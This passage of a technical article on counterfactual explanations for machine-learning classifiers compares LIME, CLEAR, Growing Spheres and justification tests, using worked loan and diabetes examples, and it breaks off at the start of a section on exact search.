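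The nearest-neighbour rule puts the boundary halfway between the original input and a counterfactual. In the loan example, the applicant is at (2, 0) and the nearest counterfactual is at (3, 0), so the rule predicts approval for incomes above $25,000. The lender refuses everyone within a distance of 1 of this applicant, but the rule predicts approval for about a fifth of them. If the counterfactual is at (4, 0) instead, the rule puts the boundary at an income of $30,000, which is correct for anyone with savings under $10,000. In this example, a counterfactual twice as far away as necessary therefore scores better on the test than the nearest one, which is the one Wachter's search is meant to find.

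## CLEAR: fidelity measured as distance to the decision boundary

CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression) produces counterfactuals along with an equation that assigns a score to every nearby input. The equation can give a fuller picture of how the classifier treats those inputs than a handful of counterfactuals does, and setting its score to the cutoff gives an estimate of where the decision changes. White and d'Avila Garcez, who built CLEAR, measure the equation's fidelity by the distance between its estimates of the boundary and the points where the classifier's decision actually changes. They developed the method because they were dissatisfied with LIME, one of the most widely used explanation methods.

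### LIME's weighted regression

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They thought that an explanation could rarely be completely faithful unless it was a full description of the model. They therefore asked only for *local fidelity*, meaning that the explanation should correspond to how the model behaves near the input in question. LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

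*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the classifier near the input and Ω penalises complexity. In practice *g* is a linear equation with a limited number of features.

LIME first makes many altered copies of the input. For a text it deletes random words, for an image it greys out random patches, and for a table it draws new feature values from distributions based on the training data. It queries the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class in question. Each copy *z* then gets a weight,

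π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²),

so a copy at distance σ from the original counts for 0.37 and one at twice that distance for only 0.02. LIME then chooses the coefficients of *g* that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))². The user sees the coefficients, usually as a bar chart of the most important features.

These charts can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier's decision on one post depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were about atheism.

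Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by training logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input. They therefore knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered over 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the right features in simple models. The test did not check whether the coefficients were the right size, and someone would need accurate coefficients to work out how large a change would flip the decision. They noted that one could estimate the surrogate's faithfulness on the sampled copies and show the estimate to the user, but left this for later work.

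White and d'Avila Garcez mainly object that LIME does not measure its own fidelity, and that this hides false explanations. They used an online tutorial by Ribeiro in which LIME explains a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) trained to recognise iris species. They compared the values that LIME's equations predicted for the flowers with the forest's probabilities. In about 20% of the explanations, the two differed by more than 0.4, which is often enough to put a flower in the wrong species.

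The complaint is a little too strong as a description of the LIME software. Its documentation lists an option that prints the surrogate's predictions, and the code also returns a measure of how well the surrogate fits the samples. Users who look for the surrogate's errors can therefore find some of them, though not from the bar chart alone.

Some of the error comes from the linear form, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1 but a linear equation can take any value. *Counterfactual Local Explanations viA Regression* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2020), a set of slides about CLEAR, shows a flower to which LIME's equation gives a score of −0.02 for one species. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes fixing this by either fitting the equation to the logit, a transformed probability that can take any value, or passing the equation's output through an S-shaped function that keeps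 it between 0 and 1. With either fix, the coefficients no longer give the change in probability directly. Random sampling adds further error, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Woodward's requirement

CLEAR's design follows the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation. According to Woodward, to explain why a variable *Y* has the value *y*, we need the actual value of its cause *X* and a generalisation that relates changes in *X* to changes in *Y*. The generalisation must be at least approximately true, give *y* for the actual value of *X*, and correctly give a different result for at least one intervention on *X*. An intervention is a change to *X* from outside that affects *Y* only through *X*. Such a generalisation lets us answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

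These interventions are difficult or impossible in most sciences, but anyone who can query a classifier can easily change one feature, hold the rest fixed and read the new output. White and d'Avila Garcez take *X* to be the list of input features, *Y* to be the classifier's prediction, and the generalisation to be a regression equation that holds near the input.

A single counterfactual doesn't show how a classifier behaves in general. In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) discuss an applicant who earns $32,000 and learns that $35,000 would have secured the loan. The classifier may ignore salary below $35,000, or $34,000 may have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is true in both cases, so he can't use it to work out which kind of classifier he faces. He also can't learn from it how much each feature contributed to his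 score, or whether one feature matters only when another is low. White and d'Avila Garcez compare explaining classifiers this way to a physics that lists counterfactuals instead of looking for the governing equations.

Deriving an event from general laws is not enough to explain it, though an older account by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that it was. In a standard counterexample, the law is that every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy. John Jones regularly takes the pills, so he avoids pregnancy. The derivation is valid but explains nothing, because he would not have become pregnant without the pills either. Woodward's condition excludes this case because no intervention on the pills changes the outcome.

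The argument is strongest for someone who wants to understand the classifier, such as a data scientist deciding whether to trust it. It is weaker for an applicant who only wants to know how to get the loan, and White and d'Avila Garcez concede that a bank customer may be content with a bar chart and a few counterfactuals. CLEAR's equation also doesn't make the advice more practical, because it leaves out how the features affect one another in the applicant's life.

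An equation can also be wrong about other inputs in the neighbourhood, whereas a valid counterfactual is certain to be true of the one input it covers. White and d'Avila Garcez accept this risk and conclude that the equation must come with a measure of its errors, as researchers had already required for rules extracted from whole networks.

### How CLEAR builds and checks its equation

CLEAR starts by finding the b-perturbations, the smallest changes in single features that flip the decision. It moves one feature at a time away from its original value in equal steps, holding the others fixed, and queries the classifier after each step until the class changes or the value leaves the permitted range. The number of queries grows linearly with the number of features, far more slowly than in a search over all combinations. The result is accurate to within one step, unless the search steps over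 a narrow region where the class changes and changes back. Some features may have no b-perturbation.

CLEAR then generates synthetic inputs, 50,000 by default, and has the classifier label them. It draws numeric features evenly across a range and categorical features in proportion to their frequencies in the training data. From these synthetic inputs it selects a neighbourhood of about 200. A third have a low probability of the class in question, a third have a probability near the cutoff, and a third have a high probability. Within each group, CLEAR takes the inputs closest to the original.

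This balance means that the neighbourhood always reaches past the decision boundary, even when the original input is far from it. White and d'Avila Garcez argue that the data must cover the whole stretch from the input to the boundary because a counterfactual explanation is about that whole stretch, even if the explanation may then seem less local. When they used only the nearest synthetic inputs, fidelity fell.

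The loan classifier from earlier shows how much the range of the sampled data can affect the estimated distance to the decision boundary. Its score is *x*₁ + 2·max(0, *x*₂ − 1) − 3, where *x*₁ is income and *x*₂ is savings, both in units of $10,000. The applicant is at (2, 0) and would need $15,000 in savings to get the loan. Suppose the sampled incomes lie evenly on both sides of hers and the sampled savings lie evenly between zero and some limit. If the limit is $12,000, a linear regression that passes through the applicant gives savings a coefficient of only about 0.08, which puts the savings she needs at $127,000. If the limit is $18,000, the coefficient is about 0.5 and the estimate is about $20,000.

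CLEAR fits its equation by stepwise regression, which adds or removes one term at a time to improve the fit. The terms can include squares of features and products of two features, which LIME's linear equations lack. The user can choose ordinary regression or logistic regression, which keeps the output between 0 and 1. In either case, the equation has to match the classifier's prediction for the original input, because that is the prediction CLEAR is explaining.

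The test compares the equation with the boundary points from the first step. For each b-perturbation, CLEAR sets the equation's output to the cutoff, keeps the other features at their original values and solves for the remaining one. This gives an estimated b-perturbation, and the error is

counterfactual fidelity error = |estimated b-perturbation − actual b-perturbation|.

White and d'Avila Garcez summarise many explanations with *percentage fidelity*, the share of b-perturbations whose error is below a threshold *T*. They count only b-perturbations that keep the feature within the range seen in the training data. Their main results use a *T* of 0.25, which is in standard deviations of the feature, according to the slides.

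A user who finds the errors too large can change the settings, for example by allowing more terms, and run the regression again. The user can also add the true boundary points to the regression data. Each boundary point has a weight of 10, compared with 1 for a synthetic input, which pulls the curve towards the points where the test measures its error.

### Fidelity errors for two patients and a loan applicant

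White and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the calculation with a small neural network that predicts diabetes. For one patient it gives a probability of 0.69. Her glucose is 0.537 and her blood pressure 3.1, both in standard deviations above the average. CLEAR's logistic regression produces the score

−0.8 + 1.73·glucose + 0.25·blood pressure − 0.31·glucose²,

where a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the cutoff. Filling in the blood pressure and setting the score to zero leaves a quadratic equation,

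−0.31·glucose² + 1.73·glucose − 0.04 = 0.

The equation has two solutions, one near zero and one above 5. CLEAR takes the one closer to the patient's value, which White and d'Avila Garcez give as 0.025. The estimated b-perturbation is therefore 0.025 − 0.537 = −0.512. The search on the network itself found −0.557, so the fidelity error is 0.045, well below the threshold.

White and d'Avila Garcez print the coefficient of the squared term as +0.31 in the first equation and −0.31 in the second, and the slides have +0.31 throughout. The negative sign must be correct, because it gives this patient a probability of 0.69, while the positive sign gives about 0.73. The sign hardly affects the estimate, since the square of a glucose value near zero is tiny.

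Small as the error is, the estimate falls on the wrong side of the boundary. The network changes its prediction only when glucose drops to −0.020, so at 0.025 it would still predict diabetes. The same thing happens in a second example, a patient with a probability of 0.72, for whom CLEAR used ordinary regression:

| Feature | Patient's value | Value at which the network's prediction flips | Value estimated from the equation | Fidelity error |
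|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.24 | −1.08 | −0.72 | 0.37 |
| Body mass index | 0.65 | −0.89 | −0.73 | 0.17 |
| Age | 0.36 | −0.92 | −0.74 | 0.18 |

Two of the three errors are below 0.25, so the percentage fidelity for this patient is 67%. But all three estimates fall short of the decision boundary, so none would flip the prediction. CLEAR reports the true values next to the estimates, so the user still receives valid counterfactuals, but the errors suggest that anything else the user infers from the equation may also be inaccurate.

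For the loan applicant, the regression on savings of up to $18,000 gives roughly the surrogate *x*₁ + 0.5·*x*₂ − 3. Its score for her is −1, the same as the lender's. It correctly estimates that she needs another $10,000 of income, but for savings it estimates a change of 2 where 1.5 is enough, so the fidelity error is 0.5. This time the estimate is too large, so if she followed it she would get the loan but save $5,000 more than necessary. An estimate of 1 would have the same fidelity error, but the lender would refuse her. Because the measure takes the absolute value, it does not distinguish a counterfactual that is larger than necessary from one that is invalid.

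### Results on five data sets

White and d'Avila Garcez compared CLEAR with LIME on five public data sets. They used a support vector machine for the iris data and neural networks for the other four. They explained 100 test inputs in each experiment and repeated the experiment 20 times with new synthetic data. Both methods could use up to 14 terms. For LIME, they raised the number of samples to 15,000 and tried several kernel widths.

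| Data set | CLEAR, without boundary points in the regression | CLEAR, with boundary points | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 80% | 80% | 26% |
| Iris species | 80% | 99.8% | 30% |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 57% | 77% | 20% |
| Credit card default (Credit) | 39% | 55% | 12% |
| Breast cancer | 54% | 81% | 14% |

Without boundary points, CLEAR's average fidelity at the 0.25 threshold is 62% and LIME's is 20%. White and d'Avila Garcez describe CLEAR's fidelity as over 40% higher, which matches the difference of 42 percentage points. In relative terms, CLEAR's fidelity is about three times as high.

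LIME did much better on ordinary measures of fit. On the credit data, its equations explained about 70% of the variation in the network's output and put over 94% of the test inputs in the same class as the network. Their predictions for the inputs themselves were off by about 8 percentage points, for example 0.48 where the network gave 0.40. Small errors like this become larger when converted to distances from the boundary. If the probability changes by 0.2 for every standard deviation of a feature, an error of 0.08 moves the estimated boundary by 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 standard deviations, and the estimate fails the test. The boundary moves even further for features that affect the output less.

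CLEAR's own equations had the same problem. In one experiment on the income data, White and d'Avila Garcez did not force the regression through the original input. The adjusted *R*², the share of variation that the equation explains, corrected for the number of terms, averaged 0.97. The equations classified 98% of cases correctly, but percentage fidelity was only 59%. White and d'Avila Garcez attribute this to the sampled neighbourhood, which sometimes misses the regions that matter most for the explanation. The missing constraint probably contributed too, because an equation that starts from the wrong score usually reaches the cutoff in the wrong place.

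Allowing more terms in the equation raised fidelity up to a point. On the income data, fidelity rose from 35% with at most 8 terms to 76% with 11 and 80% with 14, and then stopped rising. On the credit data, it rose from 27% to 39% and stayed there, even with 20 terms. An equation with 14 terms, some of them squares and products, is hard for most readers to follow, so CLEAR's reports let the user fill in the values of the less interesting features. For the second diabetes patient, this leaves only glucose and body mass index as variables in the equation.

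CLEAR is slow, taking 40 to 80 minutes to explain 100 inputs on a desktop computer, or 24 to 48 seconds each. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME, using 5,000 samples, explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest replacing their step-by-step search for b-perturbations with a more efficient one.

### Weaknesses of the measure

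The middle column of results is hard to interpret because those experiments used the same boundary points for both fitting and testing. On the diabetes data, CLEAR added about three such points to each neighbourhood of 200 or so, and fidelity rose by 20 percentage points. White and d'Avila Garcez take this as a sign that the regression now represents the neighbourhood better. It could equally mean that the regression fits the few points on which CLEAR will score it. The near-perfect result for irises suggests the second reading. With four features, the regression could use up to 14 terms (four linear, four squared and six products) to fit at most four boundary points per alternative class. The results from regressions fitted without boundary points are fairer evidence, and in those CLEAR still beats LIME on every data set.

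An equation with a perfect fidelity score can also make large errors elsewhere. In the loan example, the true boundary points are (3, 0) and (2, 1.5). The equation *x*₁ + (2/3)·*x*₂ − 3 passes through both and gives the applicant her correct score of −1, so its percentage fidelity is 100%. According to this equation, she would also qualify with an income of $25,000 and savings of $7,500. The lender would score that application −0.5 and refuse it, because savings below $10,000 count for nothing. The test can't detect the mistake because it never changes two features at once. One could check the equation on boundary points that combine several changes and were not used in the regression. White and d'Avila Garcez suggested adding boundary points with several changes to the regression data, and their slides list searching for them as a next step.

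Percentage fidelity also misses some false claims, because it counts only features that really have a b-perturbation within the training range. If the classifier doesn't use a feature but the equation implies that a modest change in it would flip the decision, the claim is wrong and the score doesn't fall. Categorical features pose a different problem, because a move from "single" to "married" has no size in standard deviations. White and colleagues later listed fidelity errors for categorical features as an addition to the original CLEAR, so the 80% on the income data probably covers only the two numeric features and not the five categorical ones.

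White and d'Avila Garcez anticipated the objection that their comparison is unfair to LIME, which wasn't designed to estimate b-perturbations. They reply that "counterfactual fidelity is an appropriate metric" if one accepts the requirements of Woodward and of Tim Miller, who reviewed over 250 papers on explanation and found that people want to know why one event happened instead of another. The reply is reasonable as a warning to users who might calculate counterfactuals from LIME's coefficients, but it doesn't show that LIME fails at its own task of naming the features that matter most near an input. The errors of more than 0.4 in the iris tutorial are better evidence of that, because the equations there give wrong values for the prediction they are meant to explain.

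Ribeiro and colleagues have moved away from linear surrogates too. White and d'Avila Garcez quote them as saying in a later paper that a model's behaviour can be extremely non-linear even locally. Their alternative, Anchors, gives a rule under which the prediction stays the same with high probability, whatever the other features are. For example, a rule might be that the classifier predicts a low income for 97% of people who have never married and are 28 or younger. Anchors identifies where the prediction is stable but doesn't measure the distance to the boundary, so CLEAR's measure can't be applied to it.

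### From distances to probabilities

In the later work, "fidelity error" has a different meaning. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* includes a CLEAR report on a person whose predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 is 0.26. Changing her record to "married" raises the network's output to 0.57. The equation predicts 0.61, so the fidelity error is 0.04. The error is now the difference between two probabilities at a known counterfactual, whereas the original measure compared two positions on the boundary. The new version works for categorical features, but it no longer magnifies errors where the output changes slowly, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

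*Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition for CLEAR Image, a version of CLEAR for image classifiers. Given a chest X-ray that a network classifies as showing fluid around the lungs, CLEAR Image uses a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same X-ray. It divides both images into segments and replaces up to four segments of the original with their healthy counterparts, trying every combination. The classifier scores each mixed image, and CLEAR Image fits a logistic regression that relates the score to which segments were replaced.

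In one X-ray, replacing segment 4 or segment 11 alone left the network's probability unchanged, but replacing both lowered it to 0.43 and flipped the classification. The regression predicted 0.44, so the fidelity error was 0.01. The counterfactuals again enter the regression with a high weight, so this was not an independent test either. The search clearly improves on changing one feature at a time. Of the 95 test X-rays, only 17% flipped after a single replacement, while 78% needed two, three or four. The remaining 5% had no counterfactual with four replacements or fewer.

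White and colleagues use the equation to find what philosophers call overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough on its own. In another X-ray, either of two segments could by itself keep the probability of disease above 0.99, and 17% of the X-rays had this property. They argue that a list of counterfactuals would miss such cases, which is true if the list contains only changes from diseased to healthy. But one could also test for them without a regression, by replacing every segment except one and querying the classifier.

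CLEAR Image depends heavily on having a healthy image that lines up with the original, and the models that generate such images can be hard to train. White and colleagues expect that without a healthy image, CLEAR Image would be about as faithful as LIME, although it would still report its errors. In *Predicting recovery following stroke*, White, Saranti and colleagues (2024) avoided generating images by using real brain scans, which they had already aligned to a common template. They replaced regions of one patient's scan with the same regions from a scan for which the network predicted a low probability of recovery. From 100 explanations they ranked 116 brain regions by importance, and the top twelve were all in the left hemisphere, as one would expect for language.

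They then trained a new network on images of the top seven regions combined with symbols for three clinical facts about the patient. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on recovered and on impaired patients, was 85%, compared with 81% for a logistic regression on the clinical facts alone. The ranking was evidently useful, but this result does not test its fidelity to the first network. Neighbouring regions are often damaged together, so a region can help a new network even if the first one relied on its neighbour. White and colleagues say they are not explaining how the classifier used its features.

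Other researchers mostly evaluate the counterfactual, not an accompanying equation. The benchmark *CEL* (2026) compares 14 methods on 18 data sets, measuring validity, plausibility, distance from the original input and the number of features changed. An error in an accompanying equation would not affect any of these measures. No method was best on every measure. Wachter's gradient search was the fastest, at under a second, and its counterfactuals were among the closest to the original inputs, but some fell in regions where real data are scarce.

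## Growing Spheres: random sampling, and whether a counterfactual connects to real data

Growing Spheres samples random inputs at growing distances from the original until one flips the classifier's decision. It needs only queries, not the gradient that Wachter's search requires. It can also change all the features together, while CLEAR looks for boundary points by changing one feature at a time. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed it for people who can run a classifier but can't see its internals or training data, such as a physician using a diagnostic tool. Two years later, the same group argued that a valid counterfactual can still be a bad explanation if no training data support the classifier's decision there.

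### How the search works

Laugel and colleagues define the cost of moving from *x* to *x′* as

*c*(*x*, *x′*) = ‖*x* − *x′*‖₂ + γ‖*x* − *x′*‖₀,

where the first term is the Euclidean distance, the second counts the changed features, and γ sets the price of each change. Minimising this sum with queries alone is difficult, so Growing Spheres deals with the two terms one after the other. The weight γ plays no part in either step.

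The user chooses a radius η and a number of samples *n*. Growing Spheres draws *n* random points in the ball of radius η around *x* and queries the classifier on each. If any of them flips the decision, the boundary may be closer, so it halves η and samples again until no point does. It then samples the shell between η and 2η, the shell between 2η and 3η, and so on, until a shell contains points that flip the decision, and keeps the one nearest to *x*.

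That point usually differs from *x* in every feature. In the second step, the program resets the feature with the smallest change to its original value and queries the classifier again. It repeats this while the decision stays flipped, then returns the last valid version. The result is always valid but can contain unnecessary changes, because the program stops at the first reset that reverses the flip and keeps all the larger changes, including any that have no effect.

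### Radius and sample size in the loan example

For the loan applicant at (2, 0), the nearest counterfactual is (3, 0), so the search should reach a radius of 1. Suppose it starts by sampling a ball of radius η = 2 around the applicant. Some of those points are approved, so η drops to 1. The smaller ball touches the boundary only at (3, 0), which a random sample will never hit exactly, so the search moves on to the shell between radii 1 and 2.

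With 10,000 points in that shell, the nearest approved point is typically about 1.004 from the applicant. With 20 points it is typically about 1.24 away, and in roughly one run in three no approved point is closer than 1.34. The search may then return a point such as (2.7, 1.2). Undoing the smaller change, the one to income, leads to a refusal, so both changes stay. The applicant would be told she needs $7,000 more income and $12,000 in savings, although $10,000 more income would have been enough.

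If the data had eighteen more features that the classifier ignored, the nearest approved point among 10,000 would typically be about 1.55 away. The second step corrects most of this, because the changes to the irrelevant features are nearly always smaller than the change in income. Once the program has undone them, an income rise of roughly $11,000 remains.

The pseudo-code in the 2017 version goes straight from the ball to the shell between 2η and 3η, which in the loan example would skip the shell that contains the nearest counterfactual. The published version, *Comparison-based Inverse Classification for Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2018), has the correct order. The mistake would hardly matter at the η of 0.001 used in the experiments. But with shells that thin and 10,000 samples per shell, the loan search would need about ten million queries to reach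 a radius of 1.

### News articles and handwritten digits

Laugel and colleagues first tried Growing Spheres on a random forest that predicts whether an article on the website Mashable will be shared more than 1,400 times. Each article is described by 58 numerical features. The forest predicted that one article, "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders", would be unpopular, and the counterfactual changed two of its features. It added 2,016 shares to the least popular Mashable article that the White House article referred to, and 913 shares to a measure of the keywords' popularity. Across 11,893 test articles, no counterfactual changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer.

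The second classifier distinguishes handwritten 8s from 9s in images of 784 pixels. Counterfactuals changed at most 62 pixels, many of them at the bottom left, where closing a loop turns a 9 into an 8. But a person would probably still see a noisy 9 in one of the printed examples. Laugel and colleagues concluded that the classifier had failed to learn what makes the digits recognisable. That may be right, but the search could also have contributed to this result. Nearly all random directions in 784 dimensions are almost parallel to any given flat boundary, so the first sampled point to cross it would be several times farther away than the nearest crossing.

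The Growing Spheres paper accepts unrealistic counterfactuals on principle. Its primary goal is "to give insights about the classifier, not the reality it is approximating", and it aims to explain a prediction whether or not that prediction is right.

### Justified counterfactuals

A classifier has to assign a class to every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, so a flexible classifier may form a small pocket of one class inside a region of another. Suppose the lender's network also approved anyone with an income between $22,000 and $23,000 and savings between $3,000 and $4,000, although the training data contained no successful applicants like that. The nearest counterfactual for the applicant at (2, 0) would then be (2.2, 0.3), only 0.36 away. The lender would approve her if she followed it exactly, but would still refuse her if her income rose to $24,000 instead.

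Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual in such a pocket *unjustified*. A counterfactual is *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the classifier correctly assigns to the same class, and the classifier's decision never changes along that path. In the original loan classifier, the approved inputs form a single connected region, so one correctly approved applicant in the training data is enough to justify every counterfactual.

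Nobody can query every point on a continuous path, so Laugel and colleagues replace it with a chain of points from *x′* to *a*. Neighboring points must be less than some ε apart, and the classifier must give all the points the same class. The decision could still change and change back between neighboring points.

Their test looks for unjustified counterfactuals around an input *x*:

1. Find the nearest training example of another class that the classifier labels correctly, and draw a ball around *x* that just reaches it.
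2. Sample *n* points evenly in the ball and query the classifier on each.
3. Set ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour.
4. Take the sampled points in the target class, add the training example, and group them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that here joins any two points within ε of each other. Points in the same cluster as the training example are justified.
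5. For the remaining clusters, sample shells that reach out to the second nearest training example of the target class, then the third, and so on. A cluster that joins up with one of these examples becomes justified. One that stops growing first, or that is still unconnected after the last example, is unjustified.

The outcome depends on *n* and ε. With too few samples, the test can miss small pockets. If ε is too large, a chain can cross the gap between a pocket and the main region, and the test wrongly counts the pocket as justified. A single isolated sample can make ε too large, so Laugel and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure. Sparse sampling can also miss a narrow corridor between two regions, so that the test wrongly counts a connected region as unjustified.

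### How often the counterfactuals were unjustified

Laugel and colleagues used four data sets: iris flowers, an artificial set of points in two interlocking half-moons, Boston house prices, and ProPublica's data on criminal defendants. They trained random forests of 200 trees on 70% of each set and used the rest for testing. For the Boston data they also trained a support vector machine, to check whether the problem was limited to random forests.

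They then ran three black-box methods on the high-risk inputs, those for which at least a quarter of the nearby target-class samples were unjustified. The methods were Growing Spheres; HCLS, which looks for the input with the highest probability of the target class within a fixed distance; and LORE, which tries to change few features.

| Data and classifier | Inputs with any unjustified samples nearby | Average unjustified share of target-class samples | Unjustified results at high risk: Growing Spheres | HCLS | LORE |
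|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% (as printed) | 37% | 37% | 30% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 16% | 14% | 0% |
| Boston, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 6% | 6% | 2% |

The 0.05% for iris is probably a misprint for 5%. The test set has at most 45 flowers, so even one at high risk would have raised the average above 0.5%.

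One unjustified sample is enough to put an input in the first column, which helps explain the high figures there, and a larger *n* would find more such samples. The last three columns show what users would receive. If a method picked a target-class sample at random near a high-risk input, the result would be unjustified at least a quarter of the time. Growing Spheres did worse than that on the two simplest data sets but much better on the others, which suggests that the pockets in those other data sets often lie farther away than a supported part of the boundary. Its failure rate over all inputs should be lower. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) reports an overall rate of 17.8% for a two-feature iris classifier with a setting chosen to produce pockets.

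On every data set, HCLS and LORE produced unjustified counterfactuals no more often than Growing Spheres did. Laugel and colleagues think this is because the two methods return counterfactuals farther from the original input. Their follow-up, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (2019), also found that less local explanations reduce the risk of unjustified counterfactuals and that the choice of learning algorithm strongly affects it. A search that gets closer to the true nearest counterfactual may therefore return unjustified ones more often.

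### Support from data and truth about the model

An unsupported pocket is still part of the classifier's behavior. If the network approves an applicant at (2.2, 0.3), she would have got the loan there, and Wachter's search could return the same point. A developer checking the network for faults would especially want to know about the pocket. Finding it meets the aim that Laugel and colleagues set out for Growing Spheres.

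Justification depends on the training data, so it can't be a measure of fidelity to the classifier alone. Suppose two lenders trained on different records but ended up with classifiers that make the same decision for every possible applicant. The counterfactual at (2.2, 0.3) could be justified for one lender and unjustified for the other. The classifier must also label the training example correctly, which depends on the world as well as the classifier. If the classifier gets every training example in a region wrong, the region provides no justification, even if the classifier's behaviour there is stable.

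Laugel and colleagues are open about this double aim, and conclude that no satisfactory method yet produces explanations faithful both to the classifier and to the real data. They defend the aim by arguing that a physician would find an explanation that rests on no existing medical cases useless, if not dangerous. The same reasoning applies to the loan applicant, who wants advice that still works if she slightly overshoots or the lender retrains the network. In his doctoral thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, Laugel (2020) applies "local fidelity" to surrogates, as with LIME, and treats justification as a separate requirement.

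They also say that a justifying example belongs to the same class "for similar reasons", but connectedness doesn't guarantee this. In the loan example, a path through approved inputs joins (3, 0) to (2, 1.5), but the first applicant qualifies through income and the second through savings. Connectedness doesn't guarantee plausibility either. An application with an income of ten million dollars lies in the same region as ordinary approved applications, so it is also justified.

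For this reason, Laugel and colleagues propose a separate *proximity* score. They take the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified training example of its class, and divide it by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one iris flower, the counterfactual from Growing Spheres scored 0.82, while the one from HCLS, which lay far from any training data, scored 12.98. Telling a loan applicant to earn a negative income, their example of implausible advice, would also score badly. They accept that both measures need refining.

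Some classifiers pass the connectedness test by design. In logistic regression, each class forms a single connected region, and in a nearest-neighbour classifier, the straight line from an input to its closest training example never leaves the class. Yet a nearest-neighbour classifier reproduces every error in its training labels, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that the link between connectedness and overfitting isn't obvious. Their early experiments also suggested that adversarial examples pass the test.

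The sufficiency measure of Dasgupta and colleagues also depends on data, but a pocket where real applicants never fall does not affect it. The justification test, by contrast, would reject a counterfactual inside that pocket.

### Several supporting examples instead of one

A single training example is weak support for a counterfactual if the example is an outlier. In *Ijuice*, Kuratomi, Miliou and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens with JUICE, their earlier method, which connects each counterfactual to one training example. They counted an example as an outlier if it was among the 5% least likely members of its class under an estimated data distribution. On average over 14 data sets, 9.5% of the supporting examples were outliers, and on one census data set 47.3% were.

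Their new method, iJUICE, takes the *k* training examples of the target class closest to the input, usually ten, and counts how many of them connect to the counterfactual. It builds a network of candidate inputs by combining feature values from the original input and these examples, and links two candidates if they differ by one small step in a single feature. The steps can be changes of category, such as from "single" to "married", which the distance-based chains of Laugel and colleagues don't handle well. An optimiser then minimises

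λ × distance − (1 − λ) × (connected examples / *k*),

and requires at least one connected example. With λ = 1 it looks for the closest justified candidate, and lower values generally give more support at a greater distance.

Kuratomi and colleagues call support from the data "faithfulness", so in their usage a counterfactual that correctly describes the classifier can still be unfaithful. They compared iJUICE with ten other methods on random forests and neural networks. Growing Spheres produced the closest counterfactuals by Euclidean distance, but it was one of the two worst methods on justification and feasibility combined. Feasibility here means changing only features that can change, in permitted directions and within realistic ranges. Growing Spheres treats every feature as continuous and enforces none of these limits.

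The comparison probably understates how many of its counterfactuals are justified. The check considers only the ten nearest training examples and paths through combinations of existing feature values, so it can miss less direct connections. iJUICE also needs the training data, which Growing Spheres was designed to do without. Laugel and colleagues had already concluded in 2019 that using training examples seemed necessary for now, even though users of black-box methods often don't have them.

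## Exact search, and why most methods sample instead

Wachter's gradient search, CLEAR and Growing Spheres can all return a good counterfactual, but none of them proves that no nearer one exists. Methods that use the network's weights can prove this by translating the network into constraints and giving them to a solver. A solver is a program that either finds values meeting all the constraints or proves that there are none. This approach has worked for small networks, but results from complexity theory suggest that no general method will always be fast for large ones. Methods that can only query the classifier have a separate limit that more computing time doesn't remove.

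### Splitting a network into linear cases

Most exact methods are for networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU takes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs *z* if *z* is positive (the unit is "on") or 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once we fix which units are on, the network's score is a linear function of its input, and finding the nearest approved input is easy.

The loan classifier has one ReLU, the term max(0, *x*₂ − 1), which gives two cases. When savings are at most $10,000, the unit is off and the score is *x*₁ − 3; otherwise, the unit is on and the score is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 5. For the applicant at (2, 0), the nearest approved applications in the two cases are the locally nearest points from before, (3, 0) and (2.6, 1.2). Every application falls under one of the cases, so comparing these two points proves that (3, 0) is the nearest counterfactual.

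A network with *n* ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so ten units allow up to 1,024 patterns and a hundred allow up to about 10³⁰. Many patterns can't occur. For example, if one unit turns on when savings pass $10,000 and another when they pass $20,000, the second is never on while the first is off. A good solver rules out large groups of patterns at once, and its speed depends mainly on how many it can rule out.

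### MACE and bisection

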